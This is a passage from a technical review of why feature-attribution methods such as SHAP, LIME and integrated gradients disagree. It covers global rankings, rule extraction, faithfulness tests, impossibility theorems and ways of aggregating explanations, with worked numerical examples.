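Averaging over more inputs also doesn't remove all of the error in the local scores. In the model from the previous section, $f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, the pure effect of $X_1$ with marginal masking is 0 at every input. If an explainer estimates this effect from 100 fresh background rows per input, the errors are positive at some inputs and negative at others, but taking absolute values makes them all positive. The mean absolute score therefore settles near 0.32 instead of 0 as the number of inputs grows. With 10,000 background rows per input, it settles near 0.03.

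### The four features over the whole distribution

The previous section scored this model at a single point. Averaging the exact absolute scores over the whole distribution gives:

| Feature | Marginal: pure | Marginal: Shapley | Marginal: full | Conditional: pure | Conditional: Shapley | Conditional: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 1.20 | **2.39** | 0 | 1.20 | **2.39** |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 1.20 | **2.39** | 0 | 1.20 | **2.39** |
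| $X_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.72 | 0.45 |
| $X_4$ | **2.33** | **2.33** | 2.33 | **3.02** | **2.10** | 1.60 |

The marginal columns are easy to check. $X_2$ is always 1 or −1 and $|X_1|$ averages about 0.80, so the interaction $3X_1X_2$ has an average size of 2.39. The three kinds of score include none, half and all of this interaction. The score for $X_3$ is always 1 or −1. The model doubles $X_4$, and $|X_4|$ averages 1.17.

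With marginal masking, $X_1$ and $X_2$ rank last, second or first, depending only on how the explainer handles one interaction. Herbinger and colleagues plot average absolute scores for marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and PredDiff (which corresponds to the last column), and the three disagree in the same way. Averaging can also change a ranking without making the explainers agree. At the point where every feature equals 1, conditional SHAP ranks $X_3$ first, but over the whole distribution it ranks $X_4$ first.

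The gap between 2.39 and 2.33 is small enough for sampling error to matter. With 1,000 inputs, about one sample in five would wrongly rank $X_4$ ahead of $X_1$ and $X_2$ by marginal full effects, but with 100,000 inputs, almost none would. Shapley values would put $X_4$ first at either sample size. Given enough data, the tests from Goldwasser and Hooker would certify $X_4$ as the top feature for Shapley values, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ as the top two for marginal full effects.

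Averaging the signed scores would end the disagreement, but only because every entry in the table would become zero.

Herbinger and colleagues also prove an exact link between local and global disagreement. If the features are independent, the squared difference between a feature's full and pure effects, averaged over all inputs and summed over all features, equals the difference between the corresponding global scores based on variance. For the term $3X_1X_2$ alone, the local difference for $X_1$ is $3x_1x_2$, whose square averages 9. The global full effect of $X_1$, which is the variance lost when the explainer masks $X_1$, is also 9, and its global pure effect is 0.

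Real models show similar gaps. Fumagalli and colleagues trained a tree ensemble on California house prices and measured how much of the variance in its predictions each feature explains. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly because it interacts with latitude and longitude. Herbinger and colleagues found that in a model of hourly bicycle rentals, whether a day is a working day matters only through interactions, so its pure effect would suggest that the model ignores it.

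The same choice is built into the standard measures of a feature's effect on accuracy. Fumagalli and colleagues classify permutation importance as a full effect and SAGE as a Shapley value. A study that uses permutation importance and one that uses SAGE may therefore rank features differently, even if both report "feature importance" for the same model, data and loss.

### Scores that move together but rank differently

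A change of baseline can alter a global ranking even in a model with no interactions. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, use an outcome that includes the sum $X_1 + X_2$, where $X_1$ has a mean of 0, $X_2$ has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If a network learns this sum perfectly, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives $X_2$ a mean absolute score of 2.02 and $X_1$ a score of 0.80. With each feature's mean as the baseline, both score 0.80. The two sets of scores for $X_2$ differ by exactly 2 at every input, so they are perfectly correlated, but the zero baseline makes $X_2$ look two and a half times as important as $X_1$.

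Koenen and Wright simulated data with known effects. When they standardised the inputs, the scores from most explainers other than plain gradients correlated strongly with the true effects. They conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. But their simulations had no interactions or correlated features, so the two causes of disagreement in the four-feature model could not arise.

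They also tested whether the explainers could separate ten features that affected the outcome from ten that did not. Plain gradients had been poor at recovering each feature's contribution to a prediction, but they separated the two groups almost perfectly when the effects were linear. This is because a linear feature's gradient equals its weight, while its contribution is near zero when its value is close to the baseline. An explainer that does worse on single predictions can therefore be better at identifying relevant features.

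### Three explainers, three sets of rules

Global rules depend on the explainer too. In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) measured this for their own method, which builds rules from features that local explanations often mark as important together. They ran it with KernelSHAP, LIME and integrated gradients on each of their 700 networks, using the mean of the training data as the baseline for all three explainers.

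One network predicts whether a person will give blood in a certain period. Its rules based on LIME and on integrated gradients were:

| Explainer | Will give blood | Will not give blood | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Last donation 1 to 4 months ago and 1,250 to 8,500 ml given in total | 250 to 4,250 ml given in total | 0.899 |
| Integrated gradients | 4,625 to 8,500 ml given in total | Last donation up to 23 months ago and first donation 2 to 98 months ago | 0.895 |

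The F1 score combines how often the rules match the network with how many cases they cover. (The paper prints the LIME rules a second time with an F1 of 0.835, the same as for one of its iris rule sets, so that figure is probably a copying error.)

A recent donation counts towards giving blood again in the first set of rules but against it in the second. For someone who last gave blood 3 months ago, first gave 60 months ago and has given 4,500 ml in total, the LIME rules predict another donation and the other rules predict none.

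Some of the difference may be superficial. CFIRE first fits the narrowest intervals that contain the cases behind a rule, so a feature can appear in a rule without excluding anyone. The interval from 2 to 98 months is so wide that it probably excludes very few people.

For a network that classifies irises, the rules from LIME and those from integrated gradients agree about the species Virginica but not about Setosa. The LIME rules identify Setosa by short, narrow petals, while the integrated gradients rules use three separate bands of sepal width and ignore the petals. A flower with petals of 1.5 by 0.2 cm and sepals of 5.4 by 3.2 cm is therefore Setosa under the LIME rules but Versicolour under the integrated gradients rules. Where they applied, the LIME rules matched the network in 93.9 per cent of cases and the integrated gradients rules in 93.3 per cent. The dataset has only 150 flowers,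 so the difference amounts to less than one flower in the test set.

Müller and colleagues then compared the explainers on F1, precision, coverage and the number of terms, using all the networks except four for which no explainer led to adequate rules. A single explainer was best on every measure for only 120 of the remaining 696 networks. Of those 120, KernelSHAP was best for 52 per cent, integrated gradients for 27 per cent and LIME for 21 per cent.

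The low total partly reflects a trade-off between length and accuracy. On most datasets, integrated gradients led to the shortest rules, but these were not always the most accurate. On data about breast tumours, for example, its rules averaged 3 terms and an F1 of 0.91, while KernelSHAP's averaged 16 terms and 0.97. Neither explainer can score best on every measure here, even if both identify the relevant features well.

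On eight of the 14 datasets, the three explainers' average F1 scores were within 0.04 of each other. The largest gap was on the wine data, where LIME scored 0.70 and integrated gradients scored 0.40.

KernelSHAP won most often but also failed most often, leading to inadequate rules for 95 of the 700 networks, compared with 50 for LIME and 26 for integrated gradients. About half of KernelSHAP's failures were on a single dataset of radar signals with 34 features. Sampling error may have contributed, since KernelSHAP and LIME had only 300 samples per explanation. But KernelSHAP had no failures on another dataset with 30 features, so the number of features can't be the whole reason. The experiment didn't vary the sample size, so it can't separate noise from differences in definition.

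### What a good fit settles

CFIRE handles the conflict by building rules from each explainer and keeping the set that best matches the network's outputs on the input data. This is a sensible way to find rules that predict those outputs, and it reduced the number of failures to 13, but a close match is much weaker evidence about which features the network uses.

The explainer only chooses the features, and CFIRE then fits the intervals to the network's predictions. As in the earlier example of income and savings, rules can fit the data perfectly and still include a feature that the network doesn't use.

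A poor fit is more informative. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" whenever the four-feature function is above zero. With marginal masking, an explainer that reports pure effects scores $X_1$ and $X_2$ zero everywhere, so neither can appear in a rule. Rules that use only $X_3$ and $X_4$ can match at most 81 per cent of the predictions, so a reader could tell that something is missing.

An explainer that reports Shapley values and one that reports full effects would both pass all four features to CFIRE at nearly every input. CFIRE would then build almost the same rules from both, even though the explainers disagree about which feature matters most. The rules would fit equally well, so comparing their fit would not resolve the disagreement.

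Rules that fit well may not reflect the explainer behind them. Müller and colleagues measured what share of the features in the rules for a test case the explainer had also marked as important for that case. On the breast cancer data, which has 30 features, this share was only 31 per cent for LIME, although its rules had an F1 of 0.82. A rule that CFIRE builds from some cases can also apply to others for which LIME had marked different features as important.

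Lakkaraju and Bastani provide a case in which the correct features are known. Their model of bail decisions was a readable set of rules that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. They built three global explanations and showed each participant, all law students, either one explanation or the model itself:

| Shown to participants | Race and gender | Jail terms and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
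|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanation with the highest fidelity correctly includes race and gender but adds two features that the model doesn't use. The third explanation gets all four features wrong, yet its fidelity is only 0.7 points lower. Lakkaraju and Bastani forced these features in or out, so the example doesn't show how often ordinary explainers produce such rules. The groups were also small, about ten people each. But the example shows that a small difference in fidelity is a poor reason to choose between explanations that name different features.

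Internal fidelity, the stricter test described earlier, doesn't settle the choice either, because it requires its own importance measure. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) adds that researchers lack a method designed to measure it on rules extracted from tree ensembles.

Müller and colleagues do not explain why one explainer works better than another for a given network. Choosing the best explainer for each network makes the networks harder to compare. If one network's rules come from LIME and another's from integrated gradients, a difference between the rules may come from the explainers. A comparison of which features two networks rely on should therefore use the same explainer for both, even if its rules fit one network slightly less well.

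## Whether conflicting explanations can be checked for correctness

A close fit between the rules and the model doesn't show which explainer is right. Researchers can't compare explanations directly with the actual reasons for a trained network's predictions, because nobody has a list of those reasons. They test explanations indirectly by changing the input, retraining the model, or building a model whose predictions they can already explain.

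### Changing the input

The deletion test, described earlier, has a counterpart in the insertion test, which starts from an empty input and adds the features back, highest scores first. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight tests of this general kind, including these:

| Test | Change to the input | Result for a good explanation |
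|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the top features | The output falls a lot |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the top features | The output stays high |
| PGI (prediction gap on important features) | Perturb the top features | The output changes a lot |
| PGU (the same for unimportant features) | Perturb the other features | The output hardly changes |
| Infidelity | Perturb any features | The output changes by the amount that the scores predict |

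These tests check different claims, so they can rank explanations differently. Suppose a model's output is $0.5\max(a,b) + 0.4c$, and all three features equal 1, which gives 0.9. One explanation names $a$ as the most important feature and another $c$. Removing $a$ changes nothing because $b$ takes its place, while removing $c$ lowers the output to 0.5, so the explanation naming $c$ scores better on comprehensiveness. But $a$ alone gives 0.5 and $c$ alone only 0.4, so the explanation naming $a$ scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity can also reverse the ranking from either test.

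All five tests also assume that the output changes because of the information in the edited features. An image with a grey hole in it may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change because of the hole itself. ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids this problem by removing the top features from the whole dataset, training a new model on what is left, and measuring the loss of accuracy. The holes are then part of the new model's training data.

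The drawback of retraining is that the new model may use different features from the original. If income and savings carry the same information, a model retrained without income can use savings instead without losing accuracy, even if the original model relied on income alone. Retraining therefore shows which features a model can do without, not which ones the original model used.

### Why the mask decides the winner

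Deletion tests have to replace the features they remove, just as explainers do. An explainer that uses the same replacement as the test has an advantage, because its scores are based on the same changes to the input.

Infidelity makes this easy to see. For a perturbation $I$ that turns the input $x$ into $x - I$, it compares the change predicted by the scores $\phi$ with the actual change:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

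For the model $2a + b + ab$ from the first section, with the input $a = b = 1$, the removal scores are 3 and 2. They exactly predict the change from setting either feature alone to zero, but overestimate the change from setting both to zero, which is 4, by 1. The Shapley values, 2.5 and 1.5, exactly predict the change for both features together but are off by 0.5 for each feature alone. If the test masks one feature at a time, the removal scores have the lower mean squared error, 0 against 0.25. If it uses all three masks equally often, the Shapley values have the lower error, 0.17 against 0.33.

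Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that the replacement value matters even for linear models. If the deletion test sets features to zero, the best possible rankings come from gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE, an explainer that uses random masks. If the test adds uniform noise, the best come from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. In the earlier example of $3a + b$ at $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, zeroing changes the output by 3 and 10, so $b$ should come first. Noise between 0 and 1 changes it by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so $a$ should come first. (Here the noise raises the output, so the test has to count the size of the change.)

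The same instability appears with a ResNet-50 image classifier. When a deletion test ranked more than 15 explainers on over 2,000 photographs, the ranking depended heavily on which of 11 replacements filled the deleted parts of the image. The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but for a bad reason, as about 80 per cent of its score came from images far from the training data. The test starts with an image that contains only the replacement, so an explainer scores well if the parts it ranks highest quickly make the image more like the training data.

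More realistic replacements can put back the evidence that was deleted. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the deleted snow, it adds more snow, so the evidence is still in the image. Picard and colleagues propose a baseline image optimised so that the last layer of the network receives no signal. It removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data, but it is still only one of many possible baselines.

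*AttributionLab* (2023) measured the effect of unfamiliar inputs using models in which the researchers had set which features were relevant. The insertion and deletion rankings matched the true ranking much less closely when the model reacted to inputs unlike its training data.

A test can also measure the same thing that an explainer is defined to compute. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that an explainer that scores features by zeroing them should in theory get the best possible score on a deletion test that measures the change in probability. That holds only for the first deletion. In the example with $\max(a,b)$, deleting $a$ and $b$ together lowers the output more than deleting any other pair, yet zeroing them one at a time gives both a score of zero. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents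 a method that optimises the insertion and deletion curves directly. When an explainer optimises a test, a high score on that test is no longer independent evidence that its explanations are correct.

### When the tests conflict

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three tests of faithfulness on five tabular datasets. They applied the tests to explanations from Deep SHAP (a SHAP estimator for neural networks), KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, each with four baselines, and to random scores. The first test was PGI. The second, ablation, perturbs features in rank order and measures how much predictive performance drops. The third, bottleneck distance, compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes of the other candidate sets.

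The first test used the exact explanations of a logistic regression, so the correct answer was known. It shuffled a growing share of them between inputs, which should lower each metric's score at every step. Only ablation's score did so. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half of the explanations were matched to the wrong inputs, and PGI did not fall steadily.

The three tests' rankings of the full set of candidates correlated poorly. PGI's rankings also changed with its settings. On a dataset of spam emails, with integrated gradients as the explainer, one baseline was best when the test perturbed up to 11 of the top features, another was best for 12 to 41, and a third was best for more than 41. With one kind of noise, random scores did better than one of the real explanations.

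The tests seem to conflict less at the top of their rankings. Barr and colleagues list the three best candidates for each test and dataset, and PGI and ablation have the same three in the same order on all five datasets. If the table is right, these two tests differ only further down, which matters less to someone who needs a single explanation. Bottleneck distance disagrees with both, but it is doubtful as a test of correctness because it gives better scores to candidates that resemble the others, so it would favor a poor candidate if most of them were poor.

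One response is to evaluate the faithfulness tests themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, so the study compared real explanations with random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best, according to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). But it is much easier to tell a SHAP explanation from a random one than to tell whether SHAP or LIME is right.

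Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single test is correct. A list of features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and the list alone doesn't show which. In their view, the test should depend on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value, relative to an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a particular correlation test with a particular distribution of masks.

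The law supports some of the choices in such a test, since the stated reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, but it leaves others open. The official guidance gives two acceptable comparisons, with the average among applicants who just passed or with the average among all applicants, and these can produce different reasons. I think choosing the test to fit the explanation's purpose is the most convincing answer to Barr and colleagues' question of which test to use, but it only helps when the purpose is specific enough to settle these choices.

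### Planting the answer

If researchers write the model themselves, they know what it computes. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and compared explainers' scores with the scores they expected. The table gives the mean squared error for four of these networks:

| Explainer | Weighted sum | Features that cancel others | Interaction | Logical AND |
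|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.175 | **0** | **0** |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.175 | **0** | 0.094 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0 | **0.055** | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME without a length limit | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

Every explainer passes the test on the weighted sum, but none is best on all the other tests. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, so the large gaps between their results probably come from sampling error or settings.

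Knowing the formula doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Lee and colleagues derived the expected scores by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, so an explainer that splits interactions differently gets an error even if it computes its own quantity exactly. The tests are more conclusive about bugs. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had none, and Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step in a popular software library. Correcting that step and the choice of output brought the error to zero.

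Planting a cause in the data is a weaker test than planting it in the model, because the trained model may not use it. Lee and colleagues trained two image classifiers on shapes with uninformative backgrounds. About 95 per cent of the scores fell inside the shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70 per cent for a vision transformer. Either the transformer used the background or the explainers were wrong about it, and the results don't show which.

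They also trained a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. In the version that did so most reliably, removing one token at a time attributed all the credit to the trigger, while integrated gradients attributed 4 per cent to it. The method that did better again matches the test, since the planted cause was the presence of a word and removing tokens measures the effect of a word's presence.

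### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from a score about the model's behaviour near an input. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
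- **A distant baseline.** The baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- **A rich model class.** The possible models include ones that combine the local behaviour in question with any simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

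Two models with one feature, income, show how the proof works. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B is $f(x) = 3x$ for $x ≤ ½$ and $f(x) = 2 - x$ for $x > ½$. The applicant has $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so every complete explainer gives income a score of 1 in both. Yet a slightly higher income would raise model A's output and lower model B's.

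Suppose a user sees the score of 1 and answers "more income would help" with probability $p$. The answer is right with probability $p$ for model A and $1-p$ for model B, and the two always add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features. In general, let the specificity be the user's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with one behaviour, and the sensitivity the lowest over all models with the other. Then

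$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The theorem rules out a guarantee that such an explainer will do better than guessing on every model in the class. It doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time on the models people actually train.

The result covers two common tasks. In recourse, the user wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better decision. In finding spurious features, the user wants to know whether a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affects the output at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this inference needs further support.

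SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements in the theorem, but meeting them doesn't support the inferences. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the result as proof that no explainer can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. Their description better fits a newer result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two equally good models rely on the features in opposite orders, a ranking faithful to each model has to change from one to the other.

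Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no explainer clearly beat chance on images. Both tasks concern small changes, which suits the local methods. SHAP and integrated gradients instead measure how a prediction differs from the baseline.

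### What agreement and disagreement prove

The theorem behind this result implies that, for any local behaviour and any score, there is a model with that behaviour for which every complete and linear explainer returns that score. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, so agreement between them adds no guarantee about what the model does near the input.

In model B, both explainers give income an attribution of 1, while the gradient is −1. An applicant who followed the majority would try to earn more, which would lower their score. The two explainers share a baseline and the property of completeness, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Agreement was also misleading for the sine function in an earlier section, where three explainers gave the feature an attribution of zero although the output was very sensitive to it.

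The disagreement in model B also does not show that any explainer has failed. Income accounts for the whole difference of 1 from the baseline, and the output falls as income rises from its current value. Both numbers are correct, but only the second answers the applicant's question. A conflict can also come from a bug, as with DeepLIFT, or from too few samples, so the step-by-step checks described earlier should come first.

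### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task precisely and then run the model on the relevant inputs. Running model B at $x = 1.1$ gives 0.9, which shows whether a small rise in income helps.

They also calculate how many runs a search for spurious features needs. Suppose the output can't change faster than a rate $L$, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ when a feature moves by up to $\delta$. With $n$ random test points, the check never raises a false alarm and finds a real effect with probability

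$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a probability of 92 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with how many features vary together, and ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, need about 20,000. The calculation also requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which users of a neural network rarely know.

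### When an explanation carries information

Knowledge of this kind is central to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. Instead of fixing a task, they ask whether an explanation excludes any pattern of predictions that the user couldn't already exclude:

1. Start with the class $\mathcal{F}$ of all functions that the model could be, given what the user knows.
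2. Keep those that make the observed prediction at $x_0$, and call this set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.
3. Of these, keep those for which the explanation would also be valid, and call this set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.
4. Draw a random sample $S$ of inputs, and compare the patterns of predictions that the two sets can produce on it.

The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, the second set can sometimes produce fewer patterns than the first:

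$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

If the user knows that the model is linear, the prediction and the gradient determine it completely. If the model may also have tiny wiggles, the gradient is uninformative, because a wiggle at $x_0$ can produce any gradient without affecting the predictions on the sample. The other explainers follow the same pattern:

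| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradient is bounded and can't change faster than a known rate |
| SHAP with marginal masking | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
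| Some input with a different prediction | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| The nearest input with a different prediction | – | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

SHAP is uninformative even for sums of single-feature trees, even though it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. This is because it gives the contribution only for the exact input value, such as an income of 30,000, and a tree of any depth can treat 30,001 differently. The last row requires a guarantee that no closer input has a different prediction, and practical search algorithms don't provide one.

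The definition is very strict in some cases and very lenient in others. It is strict about an anchor with a precision of 0.95, which counts as uninformative for deep trees because it excludes no pattern with certainty. But a new input that meets the anchor's conditions has a 95 per cent chance of getting the same prediction, which most users would consider valuable. The definition is lenient about SHAP, which counts as informative if the tree is known to have a maximum depth of 20, although such a tree can have over a million leaves and the proof needs a sample larger than that. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and leave arguments based on high probability to future work. They regard explanations as a reasonable heuristic for debugging and exploring data.

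More explanations don't help by this standard. The negative results for the explanations in the middle column hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors don't overlap. A function can satisfy each explanation by changing only in a tiny region, keeping its predictions everywhere else in the sample. An average of SHAP values over a thousand inputs is therefore also uninformative, unless the user knows something that limits how complex the model can be. The earlier theorem on discarding features avoids this problem because it requires a score of zero on every possible combination of feature values, which no finite sample of continuous data can establish.

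## Ways to reconcile or reduce disagreement

Tests of faithfulness have not shown which explainer to believe, so several researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement. Some combine the scores of several explainers into one explanation. Others train the model so that explainers agree about it, or divide the data into regions where the choice of explainer makes little difference.

### Averaging several explainers

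Scores from different explainers need a common scale before they are averaged. One explainer scored the loan applicant's salary, debt, age and job tenure at +0.40, −0.30, +0.20 and +0.05, and another scored them at +2, −3, +0.5 and −1. The plain averages, 1.2, −1.65, 0.35 and −0.475, rank the features by magnitude in the same order as the second explainer, only because its numbers are larger. Dividing each explainer's scores by the sum of their absolute values before averaging gives 0.36, −0.39, 0.14 and −0.05, which moves age ahead of tenure. The rescaled scores no longer add up to the prediction, so an average of SHAP and LIME loses the additivity that distinguishes SHAP.

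The case for averaging comes from statistics. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, suppose that a true explanation $t$ exists. If $k$ explainers return the score vectors $\phi^{(1)}, \dots, \phi^{(k)}$, with mean $\bar\phi$, then

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|\phi^{(j)}-t\|^2 \;=\; \|\bar\phi-t\|^2 \;+\; \frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|\phi^{(j)}-\bar\phi\|^2$$

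This follows from writing each error as $(\phi^{(j)}-\bar\phi)+(\bar\phi-t)$, squaring it, and averaging over the explainers. The cross terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The average squared deviation from the mean can't be negative, so the squared error of the average never exceeds the average squared error. For instance, if the true score is 2 and two explainers return 1 and 4, their squared errors average 2.5, while their mean score of 2.5 has a squared error of 0.25.

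The formula compares the mean with a typical explainer, which may be much worse than the best one. For example, if the true score is 2 and two explainers give 2 and 4, the first is exactly right and the mean is off by 1. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, prove a similar bound and conclude that an aggregate does better than one explainer alone. That conclusion is too strong, because a single explainer can be more accurate than the aggregate.

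The formula also holds for any $t$, so it is not evidence that a single true explanation exists. In the model $3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, with every feature equal to 1 and marginal masking, $X_1$ has a pure effect of 0, a Shapley value of 1.5 and a full effect of 3, so the mean is 1.5. For a user who wants the full effect, the three scores have an average squared error of 3.75 and their mean has a squared error of 2.25, consistent with the formula. But the explainer that computes full effects has an error of zero. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the general point that some predictions have more than one ground-truth explanation, for example one from Shapley values and another from the smallest set of features that is enough for the prediction.

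Averaging the scores from different explainers can produce a number that doesn't measure anything meaningful. For $f = 3a + b$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, the gradient scores are 3 and 1, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 3 and 10. If we rescale each pair to sum to 1, the averages are 0.49 for $a$ and 0.51 for $b$. If we then record $b$ in units ten times as large, so that $b = 1$ and $f = 3a + 10b$, the predictions stay the same, but the averages become 0.23 and 0.77 because a gradient depends on the unit of its feature.

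Averaging is appropriate when the explainers estimate the same quantity with independent errors. For example, the mean of ten KernelSHAP runs has a tenth of the sampling variance of a single run.

Rieger and Hansen tested the average of five gradient-based explainers on five image classifiers. They kept only the positive scores and scaled each heatmap to a total of one. On a deletion test that removes image segments, the average scored 81.1 for ResNet101, against 77.8 for the best single explainer. For ResNet50, it tied with the best single explainer at 80.9. Rieger and Hansen also found averages harder to manipulate with small changes to the image, which someone might make to hide what a model relies on.

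The second version divides each feature's mean score by the standard deviation across explainers plus a small constant. Suppose two explainers both give one feature a score of 0.4, but give another feature 0.8 and 0. Both features average 0.4, but with a constant of 0.1, the first gets $0.4/0.1 = 4$ and the second $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. This version did slightly better than the plain average on four of the five networks and tied on the fifth. But it penalises any feature whose influence comes through interactions, because explainers disagree on those features. In the four-feature model under marginal masking, it would penalise $X_1$ but not $X_4$.

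Averaging explanations also tends to spread credit over more features. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, two explanations that each assign all the credit to a single feature. Their mean, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, divides the credit evenly and so has the highest possible entropy. Bhatt and colleagues propose algorithms that search for a simpler compromise between the explanations and their mean. In this example, the simplest result again assigns all the credit to one feature, which amounts to ignoring one of the explainers.

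### Weighting explainers by how well they agree

A plain average gives a poor explainer the same weight as a good one. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, give more weight to explainers whose results fit with those of the others:

1. Convert each explainer's scores to ranks, which removes differences in scale.
2. For the input in question, find the other inputs, say five, that have the most similar rankings according to explainer A.
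3. Measure how close the same inputs are according to explainer B. The closer they are, the higher the alignment between A and B.
4. Average each explainer's alignments with the others, and use the result as its weight in an average of the ranks.

If two explainers have an alignment of 0.9 with each other and 0.3 with a third, their average alignments are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, so the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The third explainer may still be the correct one. Adding a similar explainer, such as another version of SHAP, also raises the total weight of that group of explainers without adding independent evidence.

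Because alignment is based on neighbours, it would be as high if explainer B always reversed A's ranking as if the two agreed completely, since the distances between inputs would be the same for both. It measures whether the same inputs are close together under both explainers, which can be true even when the explainers name different features. Pirie and colleagues count alignment's stability as an advantage on film reviews with 500 features, where the overlap between top features often fell almost to zero, but the low overlap may more accurately describe how far the explainers agreed.

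The evaluation of AGREE covered neural networks for eight datasets and explainers that included LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. For each dataset, a separate classifier or regression model predicted each case from its five nearest neighbours, and the consensus weights determined how much each feature counted towards distance. AGREE matched or beat the plain average of ranks on seven of the eight datasets with local explanations, but brought no improvement with global ones. Features score well in this test if they help predict the true outcome, and these may not be the features that the original network used.

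### Choosing the weights with a test

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, replace the hypothetical true explanation with something measurable. For each prediction, they choose the weights $\omega_j$ that minimise infidelity, the error in predicting how the output changes under a perturbation $I$:

$$\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_j \omega_j\, I^\top\phi^{(j)} - [f(x)-f(x-I)]\Big)^2\Big], \qquad \omega_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j \omega_j = 1$$

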